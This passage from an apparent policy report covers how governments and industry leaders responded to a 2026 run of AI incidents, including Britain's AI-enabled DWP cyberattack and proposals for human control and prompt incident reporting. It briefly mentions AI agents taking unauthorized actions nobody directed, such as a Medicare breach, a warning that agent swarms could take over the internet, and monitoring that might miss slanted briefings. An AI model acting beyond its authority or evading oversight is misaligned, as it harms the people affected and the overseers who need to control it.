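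Some responses also addressed the incidents as a group. The FTC asked for documents on safety incidents in general, and a task force created by President Trump, which Ferguson co-chairs, ordered all AI companies to report such incidents immediately. A series of small breaches can therefore build pressure that no single breach would create. It can also reduce pressure if people come to see unauthorized actions as ordinary software faults, which would make them weaker evidence of a hidden agenda. By the end of 2026 there were signs of both effects, and nobody had counted how much coverage each disclosure received.

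### Leaders divided

Political leaders remained divided after the incidents. In September, Louise Haigh, Britain's First Secretary, warned a trade union conference of "huge risks" to national security unless governments put safeguards in place. LBC's *Haigh warns of 'huge risk' from AI* reports that Trump was calling such warnings a "hoax" at the time and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Industry leaders were divided too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted development to slow down and warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, thought fears of uncontrollable AI were unrealistic.

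The US government was also divided. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that leading technology executives signed a voluntary accord on self-regulation at the White House on 29 September, and that the FTC confirmed its investigation the next day. That same week, OpenAI decided on its own to delay the launch of its newest model over safety concerns.

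British ministers changed their emphasis within two months. On 1 October, Narayan complained of too much "doomerism" in Westminster and asked for a middle ground between that and "boomerism", according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster "Doomerism" About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). By the start of December he was talking about extinction, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham was telling MPs that AI had reached a "tipping point". Narayan's statements don't strictly contradict each other, since a person can be worried about AI and still find other people's warnings excessive.

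Burnham's alarm was immediately caused by a cyberattack in late November, which took pension and welfare services offline at the Department for Work and Pensions, and a written warning from the AI Security Institute that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. The journalist Tom Ough remarks in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, a summary of press comment, that it took these two things to get Burnham "truly exercised".

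The attack may not have involved an AI system acting on its own. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that Burnham called it AI-enabled but did not say whether human hackers had used AI or an agent had carried it out. If people directed it, then a crime committed with AI tools moved Burnham more than months of disclosures about agents that nobody had directed. Pensioners who can't reach a government website are a more pressing problem for a politician than a stolen list of file names in another country.

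LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham* reports that Burnham wanted nations to "draw a line in the sand" and agree that humans must always retain control over AI. This is a poor candidate for a bright line by Schelling's standard. "Human control" raises the same sort of questions as "some gas", because a minister who signs AI-written policy papers can say that he remains in control. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that Britain hoped to win support for a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The summit is due that November, sixteen months after the attack on Hugging Face.

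Governments came closer to agreeing on a narrower rule, that companies should report incidents quickly. Trump's task force ordered it, and Australia was considering making it a legal duty, which OpenAI and Anthropic both told its parliament they would welcome. Eastern Eye's *'We're at the tipping point'* reports that Burnham also wanted prompt reporting in his international agreement. People can support such a rule without agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

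Prompt reporting works when someone recognizes that an incident has occurred. Kwon accepted that the Medicare breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not emailed the agency, and OpenAI found it only by searching the records of billions of test and training runs. Such a search can find a break-in but would probably miss a slanted briefing that a minister had asked for.
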